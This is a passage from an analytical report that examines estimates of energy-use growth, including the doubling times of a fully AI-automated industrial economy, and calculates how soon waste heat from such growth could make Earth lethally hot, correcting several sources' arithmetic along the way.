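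Von Hoerner's population projection, in the same paper, shows how extrapolation can fail. He used a 1960 study that had found that the growth rate rose with population. Growth of that kind reaches infinity at a definite date, which he calculated to be 2026. Mullan and Haqq-Misra note that the projection implied about 25 billion people by the time they wrote, when the actual population was 7.5 billion. Population growth was already slowing when he published.

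Energy use could also level off. Mullan and Haqq-Misra fitted an S-shaped curve to the historical data, one that rises exponentially at first and then levels off at 63 TW. They chose the ceiling arbitrarily, as an illustration, but the curve fits the data adequately, so we cannot tell from the record so far whether energy use will level off like this or keep growing until the Earth boils. If it levelled off at 63 TW, there would be fewer than two doublings ahead, and waste heat would warm the Earth by about 0.04 K (own arithmetic).

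Growth could also continue forever without being exponential. In 2025 world energy use rose by about 0.27 TW. If it rose by that amount every year, warming would take about 80,000 years to reach 12 K (own arithmetic).

Energy use would probably grow more slowly if population levelled off. Population rose by about 1.5 percent a year over the past half-century, so only about half a percentage point of the 2.0 percent annual growth in energy use was growth per person. If population levelled off and use per person kept rising at that pace, 12 K of warming would take about 1,400 years (own arithmetic). Murphy raises the same objection to his own projection, saying that continued growth will probably be unnecessary once population stabilises.

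Poorer countries could keep total energy use growing for a long time as they catch up with richer ones, but this would not bring the planet near the threshold. An American now uses about 9 kilowatts. Ten billion people living at that level would use 92 TW, a little over two doublings above today. To reach 21,500 TW, each of them would have to use more than 2,000 kilowatts, over 200 times today's American level (own arithmetic). It's hard to see how households could use that much, so most of the energy would have to go to industry and machines whose growth no longer depended on the number of people.

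None of this guarantees that the total will stop growing. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) notes that one country may be unable or unwilling to use more energy while humanity as a whole continues to. Slow average growth can also hide a part that is growing fast. Mullan and Haqq-Misra cite this problem in population forecasts, where a group with slightly higher growth can dominate the total within a few generations. If 99 percent of today's energy use never grows again and the remaining 1 percent, 0.2 TW, grows by 3 percent a year, the small part overtakes the rest after 155 years. The planet reaches 12 K of warming about 390 years from now, instead of the 240 it would take if all energy use grew at that rate (own arithmetic).

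Chaisson's remedy, switching to energy that already reaches Earth's surface, also has a time limit if growth continues. Tobis assumed that people could use at most a tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs, which leaves about eight doublings, or 560 years at 1 percent growth and 180 years at 3 percent. Murphy calculated that energy use starting at 12 TW and growing 2.3 percent a year would take 275 years to match the output of 20 percent efficient solar panels covering all the world's land. Perfectly efficient panels covering the oceans too would extend this only to 400 years.

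Other critics objected more to Chaisson's priorities than to his arithmetic. In a *Boston Globe* article reprinted by Common Dreams (2009), the atmospheric physicist John Merrill conceded that he could not show the estimates to be wrong, but said that many other problems needed attention much sooner. Chaisson agreed that waste heat was "not important now" and defended the longer view. *Eos*, which had published his paper, ran two comments on it in December 2008. *Current climate impact of heating from energy usage* (de Laat, 2008) addressed the present effect, and a geoscience database files *Comment on "Long-Term Global Heating From Energy Use"* (Fleming, 2008) under the history of geophysics. There is little to dispute about the present effect, since greenhouse gases add far more heat.

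In the same article, Yangyang Liu, an atmospheric scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, thought that Chaisson might have overestimated the warming because machines will probably waste less energy in future. But eliminating all of today's conversion losses would gain only one and a half doublings, or 46 years at 2.3 percent growth (own arithmetic). Her other doubt, whether energy use will level off at some point, matters far more.

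### Can output grow without energy?

Murphy also argues that if energy use must stop growing, the economy must eventually stop growing too. He made the case in a blog post, *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, which recounts a dinner conversation with an economics professor. The economist Noah Smith, who had trained in physics, responded in 2012 and later reposted his response on Noahpinion.

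Smith accepts that physics prevents energy use from growing by 2.3 percent a year forever, but he denies that economists ever assumed it would. The "long-term" growth in their models means a trend over a few decades, and he doubts that anyone makes economic decisions with the year 2400 in mind. Curtis and Lugauer's work supports this. They calculate very large losses from waste heat in the distant future, but these losses hardly count at the discount rates economists usually use, which give less weight to later harm.

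The harder question is whether output can keep rising on a fixed supply of energy. Output is the value of what people produce, and value need not rise in step with energy use. Murphy's dinner companion suggested virtual reality, where a simulated apple could please as much as a real one but use far less energy. Murphy answered that some people would refuse to live that way and that everyone still needs food, so energy use could not shrink indefinitely. Smith replies that it doesn't have to, because total output still grows if a few holdouts stay as they are while everyone else's simulated life keeps improving.

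Murphy also argued that energy can never become a negligible part of the economy. If it were cheap enough, somebody could buy all of it and bring everything else to a halt, so the price would have to rise. Smith counters that air is essential and free, yet nobody has cornered it. The comparison is weak, because air is free only as long as there is far more of it than people use, and energy under a fixed ceiling would be scarce. Food is a better comparison because it is both scarce and essential, yet it takes a much smaller share of spending in rich countries than in poor ones.

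By the end of his post, Murphy grants that life could keep improving in an economy with constant energy use. He prefers to call this development, but Smith points out that economists call it growth, so their disagreement on that point is largely about a word. They disagree more substantively about how far this improvement can go. In *The Outer Limits*, Murphy says that virtual goods also need computers and power, citing bitcoin mining, and that demand for physical resources can shrink only so far. Smith expects growth to end eventually because people will find ways to change their desires until they are satisfied with what they have.

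Economic growth heats the planet only through the energy it uses. If Smith's argument is right, people could keep getting richer without approaching the threshold, which removes one reason to expect that we will reach it. The United States offers some support for this, since its economy has grown by about two-thirds since 2000 while its energy use has stayed flat. However, some of the energy behind American consumption is now used in foreign factories.

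In Curtis and Lugauer's model, production releases heat, the heat warms the planet, and the warming reduces both output and productivity growth. Better technology lowers the heat released per unit of output by a fixed percentage each year. If that percentage exceeds productivity growth, which they set at 1.9 percent, waste heat causes no warming. If it is lower, warming slows the economy until output grows only as fast as heat per unit of output falls. If heat per unit of output never falls, growth eventually stops.

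The model's dates are much too early. In the model, the temperature rises by 1 to 2 K by 2100, whereas growth of 1.5 percent a year from 20 TW would cause about 0.04 K of warming by then (own arithmetic). The model also starts from a waste-heat flux of 0.1 watts per square metre instead of 0.04, but that explains only a small part of the gap. The long-run condition doesn't depend on the dates, because waste heat must stop rising for the temperature to stop rising.

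The paper seems to understate how close the world has come to meeting that condition. Curtis and Lugauer assume that heat per unit of output falls by 0.4 percent a year, the difference between growth of 1.9 percent in output per person and 1.5 percent in energy use. But the 1.5 percent looks like growth in total energy use, and total output, which also reflects population growth, grew by about 3.4 percent a year. On that basis, heat per unit of output fell by 1.9 percent a year, just enough in their model to prevent warming if population stays constant. With Mullan and Haqq-Misra's 2.0 percent for energy use, it fell by 1.4 percent (own arithmetic). Heat per person would then grow by half a percent a year, and severe heat stress would be about 1,400 years away.

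## How quickly an automated economy might double

Past growth rates come from economies in which people do the work. A company can build a second factory, but it can't produce the workers to staff it, so extra machines soon stop adding much output. Binder argues that this is why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment.

If AI systems could do everything that workers do, including controlling robots, labour would become one more thing that factories make. Owners could then reinvest nearly all output in more factories, mines, power stations and robots. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* bases its argument on constant returns to scale, the widely accepted economic idea that twice as many workers with twice as many tools and factories produce about twice as much. Writers on the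 subject call the resulting growth an industrial explosion.

Its speed depends on how quickly the whole system of machines can copy itself. Suppose that machines worth $100 make new machines worth $80 in a year, while $10 worth wears out (invented figures). If the owners reinvest everything, the stock *M* grows at

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = (0.80-0.10)\,M = 0.70\,M$$

The doubling time is 0.693/0.70, or almost exactly one year. The stock doubles even though the original machines add only $70, because the new machines start making others straight away. Nobody has ever observed an economy growing like this, so all the estimates below are theoretical.

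### The first doublings, with today's technology

In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how fast robots would multiply at first, assuming present-day machinery and a cheap, unlimited supply of AI to run it.

In one calculation, Davidson and Hadshar compare the value of factories with the value of what they produce. In 2022, US manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would need about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. They then adjust this figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the comparison ignores human labour, which makes up roughly half the cost of new capital. But automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. After these adjustments, they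 estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

Only the two years come from data. The management factor is extrapolated from how much the best workers and firms outperform average ones today. The calculation covers only manufacturing, and factories can't double for long unless the mines and power stations that supply them double too.

The other calculation estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with good direction, be twice as productive, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But today's price includes only a small part of the cost of the robot factory, which the owner spreads over perhaps ten years. If the robot population doubled every year, the number of factories would have to double too. Davidson and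 Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to one or two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace expensive human designers and managers.

They are right to give this method less weight. A worker earns $40,000 because workers are scarce, and large numbers of robots would end that scarcity. Robots are also a small part of what an economy has to copy in order to double. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, but the whole economy in his model takes about a year to double.

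Forethought's main text puts the initial doubling time at about a year, but its appendix ends with "on the order of a few years". The appendix mentions that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years, which may explain the more cautious wording.

Binder's estimate includes the mines and power stations. He published the full calculation in 2026 as a series on the forum LessWrong, starting with *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, and discussed it in a podcast interview, Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*. The calculation uses input-output tables, in which US government statisticians list what each industry buys from the others. The 2017 tables cover 402 industries, and Binder uses the 398 that match up as both buyers and sellers.

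Let *x* be the list of all industries' outputs. The matrix *A* gives the materials and services that each dollar of output uses up, *D* the equipment that wears out, and *K* the equipment and buildings that the industry must own. If people consume nothing, everything left after materials and repairs becomes new capital. When all industries grow at the same rate *λ*, this means

$$(I-A-D)\,x = \lambda K x$$

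where *I* is the identity matrix, so that *Ix* is simply *x*. In a paper published in German in 1937 and in English in 1945, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest growth rate such an economy can sustain, along with the mix of industries that achieves it. With a single industry, the equation reduces to a division. If a dollar of output uses 50 cents of materials, wears out 5 cents of equipment and requires 75 cents of capital, *λ* is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6 per year, and output doubles in 1.2 years (invented figures).

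Every industry on this path, including energy, grows at the same rate. So as long as production methods stay the same, energy use doubles as fast as output.

The table below shows the main results of part 1. The doubling times in the first two rows are this report's own calculations. "Emergency hours" means running plants for as long as their managers say they could in a national emergency.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
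|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present working hours | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Cost of robots and computers, emergency hours | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Also construction delays, poorer ores and renewable power | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Also some consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Running every plant around the clock would bring the third row down to nine months. In his later article, Binder gives rounder figures: about one year, well under two years with construction delays, and closer to two years than one for an economy that replaces fossil fuels at today's costs. If people consumed half of all output and reinvested the rest, the economy would double every 20 months.

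The result doesn't depend much on American data, since tables for other rich countries give similar rates. It doesn't depend much on the price of robots either. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and AI workers needed ten times as much computing, the economy would still double in just over two years at present working hours.

The computing figure is the least certain, because estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude. On the central estimate, one server, costing $425,000 including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers. If the true requirement were a hundred times higher, the server would replace only 1.3 workers and take nearly five years to earn back its cost at $70,000 per worker a year (own arithmetic). The cost of computers would then slow growth considerably, at least until they became cheaper.

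### Getting from today's economy to a self-copying one

An economy can't reach these rates immediately. Today's industry makes plenty of consumer goods but few robots, and too few of the machine tools needed to build more robots. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Power supply grows slowly because it is already a large part of the economy and expensive to expand. With longer construction delays and less saving, the first doubling could take up to seven years.

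For waste heat, this delay matters more than the number of robots. 80,000 Hours suggests that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could make 100 million to a billion human-sized robots a year. But a robot uses about a kilowatt, so a billion of them would draw 1 TW, or 5 percent of today's energy use (own arithmetic). The number of robots could double many times before the planet's energy use changed noticeably.

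Forethought expects an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers through phones and sensors. More productive workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Output would grow roughly tenfold in total, or a little over three doublings, without any new robots. This seems too optimistic for energy-intensive goods, because existing power stations couldn't support ten times as much steel production, however well AI directed the workers. If electricity supply takes four years to double, it would slow this stage too.

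### How growth could speed up

Both starting estimates assume that machines don't improve. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* partly relaxes that assumption by letting an automated economy choose different methods, but only using technology that exists or once existed. It finds doubling times of four to eight months.

Some of the gain comes from leaving out what only people need, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. That alone gives a doubling time of about nine and a half months (calculated here from the growth rate). More comes from using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Building a machine to last 30 years is wasteful in an economy that doubles every year, because output would grow a billionfold in that time and the machine would soon be a negligible part of the total.

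Old production methods would also help the economy double faster. A steel mill of 1947 employed more workers than a modern one but needed less machinery per ton. The extra workers became a disadvantage when wages rose, but robots and computers would do the work for about 8 percent of present wages. In the calculation, the American economy's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947 because companies kept replacing workers with expensive equipment. Binder calls part 3 a "grab bag" of effects and is most confident in the savings on offices and other things for people. The gains from old methods seem less certain, since nobody has tried to run 1947 industry with robots.

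Technology would also improve as factories gained experience. In many industries, costs fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles, a pattern known as an experience curve. According to Forethought, halving costs takes 1 to 2.5 doublings of production in hardware industries, 2 to 10 in energy and about 3 for the economy as a whole. Computer chips, at 0.2, are far outside the usual range. Davidson and Hadshar assume that the growth rate doubles whenever robots become half as expensive, and conclude that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the robot population.

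If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three might take a year each, the next three six months each and the three after that three months each. All the later doublings together would take no longer than the first three (own arithmetic). No real process could keep accelerating like that, and construction delays would interfere early on.

Part 3 gives a simple formula for the effect of delays. If capital produces a fraction *a* of its own value each year, and new capital takes *τ* years to start working, the growth rate satisfies

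$$\lambda = a\,e^{-\lambda\tau}$$

Solving it for two values of *a* gives these doubling times (own arithmetic, ignoring wear):

| Delay before new capital works | Capital makes 80% of its value a year | Capital makes 800% of its value a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | 14 months | 3.5 months |
| 3 years | 2.2 years | 11 months |
| 10 years | 4.3 years | 2.2 years |

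Making machines ten times cheaper makes growth ten times faster if there are no construction delays, but only four times faster if there is a six-month delay. So cheaper machines can't bring doubling times down to weeks unless construction also becomes far faster.

Applying the robots' experience curve to energy has a further problem. Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far, so total production can double many times quickly and cheaply. Other manufacturers have been making steel, cement and power stations for over a century, so total production of these can double only if the industries become huge. Forethought acknowledges that one type of equipment with a poor experience curve could hold back all the others.

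The paper's own extrapolation shows how uncertain the doubling time is. It assumes the number of robots grows a billionfold, until they use 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth. Depending on the curve, the final doubling time is a few days, a few hours or less than a second. The last is physically absurd, and the others come from extending curves far beyond any data.

### The fastest growth that energy allows

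Building an energy system takes energy, and the energy payback time is how long the system needs to produce as much as its construction used. If that time is *T*, the system can't grow faster than a rate of 1/*T*, even if nothing else limits it, so its doubling time is at least 0.693*T*. For example, a system with a payback time of ten days needs at least about a week to double.

This limit is currently severe for solar power. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* puts the payback time of an electricity sector built from today's solar farms at 1.6 years, which means a doubling time of at least 1.1 years. Part 4 then examines how light a solar power system could be if robots installed it and it had to last only one year.

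The panel in this design is a plastic film that robots unroll on the ground and staple down, like the sheeting farmers lay over crops. A square metre weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 megajoules to make. In a sunny place it delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it takes 28 hours to generate the energy used to make it (own arithmetic). Adding batteries to supply power at night and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line to carry it to users raises that time to 10.4 days.

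The factories that make all this take energy to build too, and in a fast-growing economy they are always young and have had little time to earn it back. Part 4 finds that they add 154*λ* days to the payback time, where *λ* is now the growth rate per day. The payback time multiplied by the growth rate can't exceed 1, so at the limit

$$154\lambda^2 + 10.4\lambda = 1$$

The calculated growth rate is 0.054 per day, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building the factories raise it to 16 days. Part 4 covers four versions of the system, with and without batteries and long transmission lines. Even with up to twelve days of transport delay at every step of the supply chain, the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

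This is an upper limit on growth, not a forecast. Robots, vehicles and chips need much longer supply chains than plastic film. Binder accepts that they could limit growth more than energy does, and his tables suggest that they would. Under today's methods, making all energy free would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, shortening the doubling time from seven months to five and a half (own arithmetic). To double in weeks, the economy would need similar improvements in nearly every industry.

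Nobody has built the system. Manufacturers don't yet make its type of solar cell at scale, and researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for hundreds of hours, not a year. Binder used an AI model, Claude Opus, to help design the system and estimate the size of its factories. In these estimates, most of the factories are one to six times lighter than their present-day counterparts, but the delivery fleet is 19 times lighter. The limit could be off by a factor of several and still be under a year, but it is only an estimate.

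The bound of ten days to a month for plastic solar film shouldn't be used as the doubling time of waste heat. Solar panels on the ground add little heat, so an economy running on them would warm the planet much less than its energy use suggests. Approaching the threshold would take another source, such as nuclear power. According to Part 4, fission plants could in principle also generate the energy used to build them within days or weeks, but they are large and take a long time to build, and fusion would probably be worse.

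The other argument for doubling times of days or weeks comes from animals. Forethought notes that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so these self-copying "machines" with brains already reproduce far faster than factories. It uses these rates as a guide to how fast robots could eventually reproduce at most.

The comparison shows that physics allows complex things to copy themselves quickly. It is weak evidence about how fast an industrial economy could double, because flies and rats eat food that plants have already made, while machines would also have to copy their own power supply, mines and chip factories. Algae collect their own energy and can double in a few hours, but they can't generate electricity or send power over long distances (see part 4).

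### How well the estimates hold up

The estimates rest on quite different kinds of evidence:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Binder, present methods | 1 to 2 years | US production data; full automation assumed |
| Forethought, initial speed | About 1 year, or a few | US data on factories, wages and prices; rough adjustments |
| Binder, improved methods | 4 to 8 months | US data since 1947; estimated savings |
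| Binder, limit from energy | 10 days to a month | Engineering design that nobody has built |
| Forethought, eventual speed | Days or weeks | Analogy with animals |

The estimates near one year are the best supported, although even these rely on data from an economy run by people. The world's stock of robots has grown more slowly, last taking six years to double, according to Forethought, while 80,000 Hours says that production of AI chips is doubling roughly every year. Neither figure tests the theory, because people still make the robots, and a small industry can grow quickly by drawing workers and materials from the rest of the economy, which a whole economy cannot do.

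A more conventional growth model gives slower growth. 80,000 Hours reports that the research group Epoch AI found output would grow 30 percent a year if a general-purpose robot cost less than $10,000. At that rate, output would double every 2.6 years (own arithmetic).

#### Permits, chips and machine tools

Binder's faster estimates assume that permits take no time. *Heretical thoughts on AI*, a forum post about an essay by the economist Eli Dourado, argues that the main obstacles in some of the largest industries are regulatory, legal and social, so better technology wouldn't remove them. The table of delays above shows that if every new machine and building had to wait ten years, capital that makes 80 percent of its value a year would still double in 4.3 years, seven times faster than energy use has grown historically. Slow approval therefore doesn't rule out an industrial explosion, but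 a refusal to approve projects could. Binder replies that some state or country would always approve them because the profits and military advantage would be so large.

In the comments on part 1, a reader argued that advanced chip production is so complex and slow to expand that it might limit growth, perhaps after several doublings. Binder answered that chips are a small share of all capital, so the economy could start building chip plants earlier and build more of them. But he admitted that his tables might obscure the problem by including chips in a larger industry. This is a weakness of the method, because a table of dollar values can't show that a cheap but irreplaceable machine comes from only one supplier.

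Saville (2026) raises a similar concern about computer-controlled machine tools, saying that the supply of operators is running out. Robots would fill those jobs. A shortage of the tools themselves would slow growth at first, but perhaps not for long, since the machine-tool industry could reproduce its own capital in about a month, by the estimate in part 4.

#### Tasks that machines can't do

The strongest objection to rapid doubling comes from economists who study economies where machines do most tasks but not all. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the remaining tasks "weak links". Production needs every task, so a vast improvement in some adds little while others stay slow. Jones and Tonetti find that machines' productivity at given tasks has improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so automation raises growth by moving tasks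 from people to machines. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a discussion of the work, attributes about half of past economic growth to automation.

That history suggests slow change, because automation on this scale has gone on for generations without causing an explosion. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes the paper's projections that output will be only 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix instantly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Growth accelerates only after machines take over the vast majority of such tasks.

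Binder replies that freed workers could move into whatever tasks remain. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the rest. The twentyfold arithmetic is sound, but that is only 4.3 doublings, and severe heat stress takes about 10.1, or 1,075-fold growth. For the same workforce to support that much growth, people's share of the work would have to fall below 0.1%, unless they became much faster at it (own arithmetic).

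Even a small share of work left to people could therefore stop growth well short of the threshold. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that checking the machines' work would be left to people, and that 1 percent of human oversight would be enough to prevent explosive growth. By the same arithmetic, that 1 percent would allow a hundredfold increase, or 6.6 doublings. Oversight differs from other tasks, though, because people could choose to do less of it.

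*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) looks to physical work for the tasks that would still need people. Moravec's paradox is that the tasks people find easiest, such as moving about and handling objects, are often the hardest for machines. In the paper's model, human labour remains necessary however much computing power there is, if at least one essential physical task is infinitely costly to automate. The conclusion follows, but the paper assumes that such a task exists. Human bodies already do every physical task in today's economy, so no law of physics obviously prevents a machine from doing the same.

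A self-copying industrial system depends on fewer tasks than the whole economy does. Binder points out that it needs miners, builders and machinists, but not doctors, lawyers or babysitters. Human services could hold down the growth of GDP, which measures value, while physical production and its waste heat grew rapidly. So a forecast of modest GDP growth doesn't by itself imply modest growth in energy use. Still, one hard-to-automate task in mining or chip-making would be enough to slow the industrial system.

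#### Forecasts of modest growth

Other economists expect much less from AI. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Daron Acemoglu estimates that it will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, and probably by less than 0.53 percent. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI will add 1.5 percent to American GDP by 2035.

These forecasts are about AI that helps with some tasks, not machines that do all of them. Binder complains that such estimates effectively assume AI will keep its 2023 abilities. But in part 1 he concedes that the economists may be right, because predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen. The two sides disagree mostly about when, or whether, machines will be able to do all the work, and much less about what would happen afterwards.

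In the fastest scenario that the sceptics Jones and Tonetti consider, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger himself expects at least 30 percent because he thinks automation will come sooner. An economy doubles in 5.7 years at 13 percent growth and in 2.6 years at 30 percent (own arithmetic). If energy use keeps pace with output, even the sceptics' fastest case has it growing about five times as fast as it has historically.

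#### Who would want so much

Another reader of part 1 asked who would buy all these products, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Others answered that rival states or companies could keep building for an arms race or their own projects, even without consumers. Household demand would probably run out much earlier. Binder estimates that giving everyone a wealthy American's living standard would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting new luxuries. Tenfold growth is only 3.3 doublings.

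A commenter on Moorhouse (2026), the forum page for the interview with Binder, says his work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This seems right, because the input-output tables can show how fast fully automated industry could copy itself, but not whether engineers will manage to automate it or whether its owners would choose to keep it growing.

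## The result at fast doubling times

If world energy use doubled every year from today's 20 TW, it would reach the level for severe heat stress in about ten years and the level for boiling water in about thirteen. The table covers the doubling times that writers on automation have proposed (own arithmetic):

| Doubling time of all energy use | Growth per year | Years to +12 K | Years to 373 K |
|---|---|---|---|
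| 2 years | 41% | 20 | 27 |
| 1 year | 100% | 10 | 13 |
| 6 months | 300% | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 3 months | 1,500% | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 1 month | about 410,000% | 0.8 | 1.1 |

If energy use doubles every year, which is roughly the best-supported estimate for a fully automated economy, Earth would become lethally hot in about a decade. For that to happen in "a few years", the world's total energy use would have to double every six months or faster. Reaching 12 K of warming in three years would take a doubling every 3.6 months.

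Climate feedbacks shorten these times a little. At a climate sensitivity of 3 K, power use reaches the threshold for severe heat stress after 8.6 doublings instead of 10.1. That is 17 months sooner if power use doubles every year, and about four months sooner if it doubles every three months. The table shows when power use reaches each threshold, but the surface would take longer to warm.

People would have very little warning. After five years of annual doubling, people and machines would use 640 TW, 32 times as much as today, yet waste heat would have raised the equilibrium temperature by less than 0.4 K. The first degree of warming would take 6.4 years, and the next eleven degrees only 3.7 years. If use doubled every six months, these periods would be 3.2 and 1.8 years (own arithmetic).

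The last doubling before heat stress would add about 10,750 TW. A large nuclear reactor releases about 3 GW of heat, so supplying that power would take about 3.6 million new reactors (own arithmetic), compared with the roughly 440 the world has today.

### How writers on AI risk make the argument

In the 2024 podcast *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, 80,000 Hours interviews Shulman, an independent researcher who has influenced how people at AI companies picture the future. Its introduction suggests that "every few months could be a conservative estimate" for how often a machine economy could copy itself. It calls waste heat the physical limit on Earth that would be hardest to engineer around, and warns that the planet could rapidly become uninhabitable for people and other animals.

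The introduction gives no date, but its argument implies a few years. If "every few months" means every three or four months, and energy use doubles as fast as the economy, 10.1 doublings take between two and a half and three and a half years (own arithmetic).

Waste heat would become dangerous far below the threshold 80,000 Hours gives, which is the point where the economy generates more heat than the Earth radiates into space. The Earth radiates about 121,500 TW, and less than a fifth of that in waste heat would be enough for 12 K of warming. If waste heat matched the full amount, the average surface temperature would settle at about 69 °C (own arithmetic).

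In the interview, Shulman gives a separate doubling time for energy: "it's like a one-month doubling time". He starts from studies that put solar panels' energy payback time at about two-thirds of a year for thin panels in very sunny places. Building new factories quickly would lengthen the payback time. But the price of solar panels has fallen from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1, and he thinks another tenfold improvement or so is well within physical limits.

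The arithmetic roughly supports a doubling time of a month. A tenfold improvement would cut a payback time of eight months to 24 days, which would allow a doubling time of 17 days if the factories needed no energy. Doubling in a month instead leaves some energy for the factories (own arithmetic). The fall in price is weaker evidence, since panels can become cheaper without taking less energy to make.

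The larger problem with applying Shulman's estimate to waste heat is that it is for solar power, and panels on the ground add much less heat than they deliver in power. At one doubling a month, 10.1 doublings would bring lethal heat in about ten months, but only if reactors or space-based collectors doubled that fast. His solar figures don't show that they could.

He also estimates that harvesting 5 to 10 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth would provide a million watts per person, which he describes as close to what the planet could sustain. For eight billion people, that is 8,000 TW. Generating it all in reactors would cause a lethal 12 K of warming at a climate sensitivity of 3 K, while generating it from sunlight would cause much less (own arithmetic).

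The host, Rob Wiblin, finds the pace of construction hard to believe. He imagines building thousands of nuclear plants every couple of months, when the world now struggles to build a dozen a year. Shulman replies that the robots and machines doing the building would multiply too, so each would have no more to build than before. His reply holds only if every part of the supply chain grows at the same pace.

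Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, warn that an AI-run economy expanding its own hardware could overheat the planet "orders of magnitude faster than traditional macroeconomic models predict". They don't give a doubling time, but they suppose, for illustration, that the planet reaches its limit when AI-managed production is ten times today's human production. At today's energy use per unit of output, that much production would use about 200 TW and warm the Earth by only 0.12 K (own arithmetic).

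Zhu and Zhu expect an abrupt ecological collapse rather than steady warming, so their limit could be lower than 12 K. But 200 TW is only 0.4 watts per square metre, and greenhouse gases already add several times as much. They also claim that the Earth is already losing heat at close to its maximum rate, but it now emits 238 watts per square metre, and the limit for a very humid atmosphere is around 300.

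### Naudé's estimate of 26 years

In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026), Wim Naudé, an economist at RWTH Aachen University, argues that the Industrial Revolution began the final phase of human history. He first repeats Murphy's calculation, which gives about 414 years to the boiling point. He then supposes that an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, raises GDP growth to 35 percent a year. He concludes that the Earth would reach the boiling point about 26 years after the superintelligence was invented.

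Starting from 18 TW, he needs energy use to reach 220,165 TW, a rise of about 12,200-fold. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 9.41. With continuous growth at rate *r*, the time is

$$t = \frac{9.41}{r}$$

Naudé gets *r* by multiplying 35 percent by a "0.9 correlation" between GDP growth and energy growth. The product is 0.315, but he writes it as 0.35. He then puts 0.315 in the growth formula but divides by 0.35 in the next line. This gives 26.9 years, which he reports as 26. Dividing by 0.315 would give 29.9 years, consistent with the "approximately 30 years" he states elsewhere in the paper.

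His growth rates give a doubling time of 2.0 or 2.2 years. He also assumes continuous growth here, whereas he used yearly compounding in the 414-year calculation. With yearly compounding at 31.5 percent, the answer would be 34 years (own arithmetic). These slips change the date by less than a decade.

Using a correlation is a more basic mistake. A correlation of 0.9 means that GDP growth and energy growth rise and fall together closely, but it doesn't show how much energy use grows when GDP grows by 1 percent. Energy growth could be perfectly correlated with GDP growth and still be only a tenth as fast. The calculation needs the ratio of the two growth rates.

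Over roughly the past half-century, energy use grew by 1.5 to 2.0 percent a year while output grew by about 3.4 percent, a ratio of 0.44 to 0.59. If that ratio held while GDP grew by 35 percent a year, boiling would take 46 to 61 years instead of 26 (own arithmetic). But the past ratio may be a poor guide to an economy of self-copying machines. Binder's calculation assumes that energy use doubles as fast as output, a ratio of 1. Naudé's 27 years is correct on that assumption, though he reached it by accidentally dropping the 0.9.

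The boiling point also comes too late to show how long people could survive. Naudé acknowledges that they would probably die long before then, but he doesn't calculate when. At his growth rates, severe heat stress would come after 20 to 22 years, by this report's calculation.

His count starts when the superintelligence is invented, which assumes that growth jumps to 35 percent immediately. He cites *AI 2027*, a published scenario in which the invention happens by the end of 2027, so Earth would reach the boiling point in the mid-2050s. Any years spent building robots and power stations would delay that date.

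He expects that efficient computers won't prevent the overheating. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit, so if the number of operations keeps doubling, energy use must eventually rise too. But that could take a long time. If chips became a million times more efficient before reaching the limit (an invented figure), computing could double every two years for 40 years without using more power, which is longer than the 26 years in his projection. Smelters and vehicles have much less room to improve.

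### Why robots and chips can't stand in for the whole world

The easiest mistake in these calculations is to apply the doubling time of something small, such as robots or AI chips, to all energy use. Shulman notes that a $30,000 AI chip could pay for itself in 300 hours if it did the work of someone paid $100 an hour. If world energy use doubled every 300 hours, Earth would become lethally hot in about four months (own arithmetic). Shulman doesn't draw that conclusion, and he explains that the cost of new chip factories would lengthen the doubling time.

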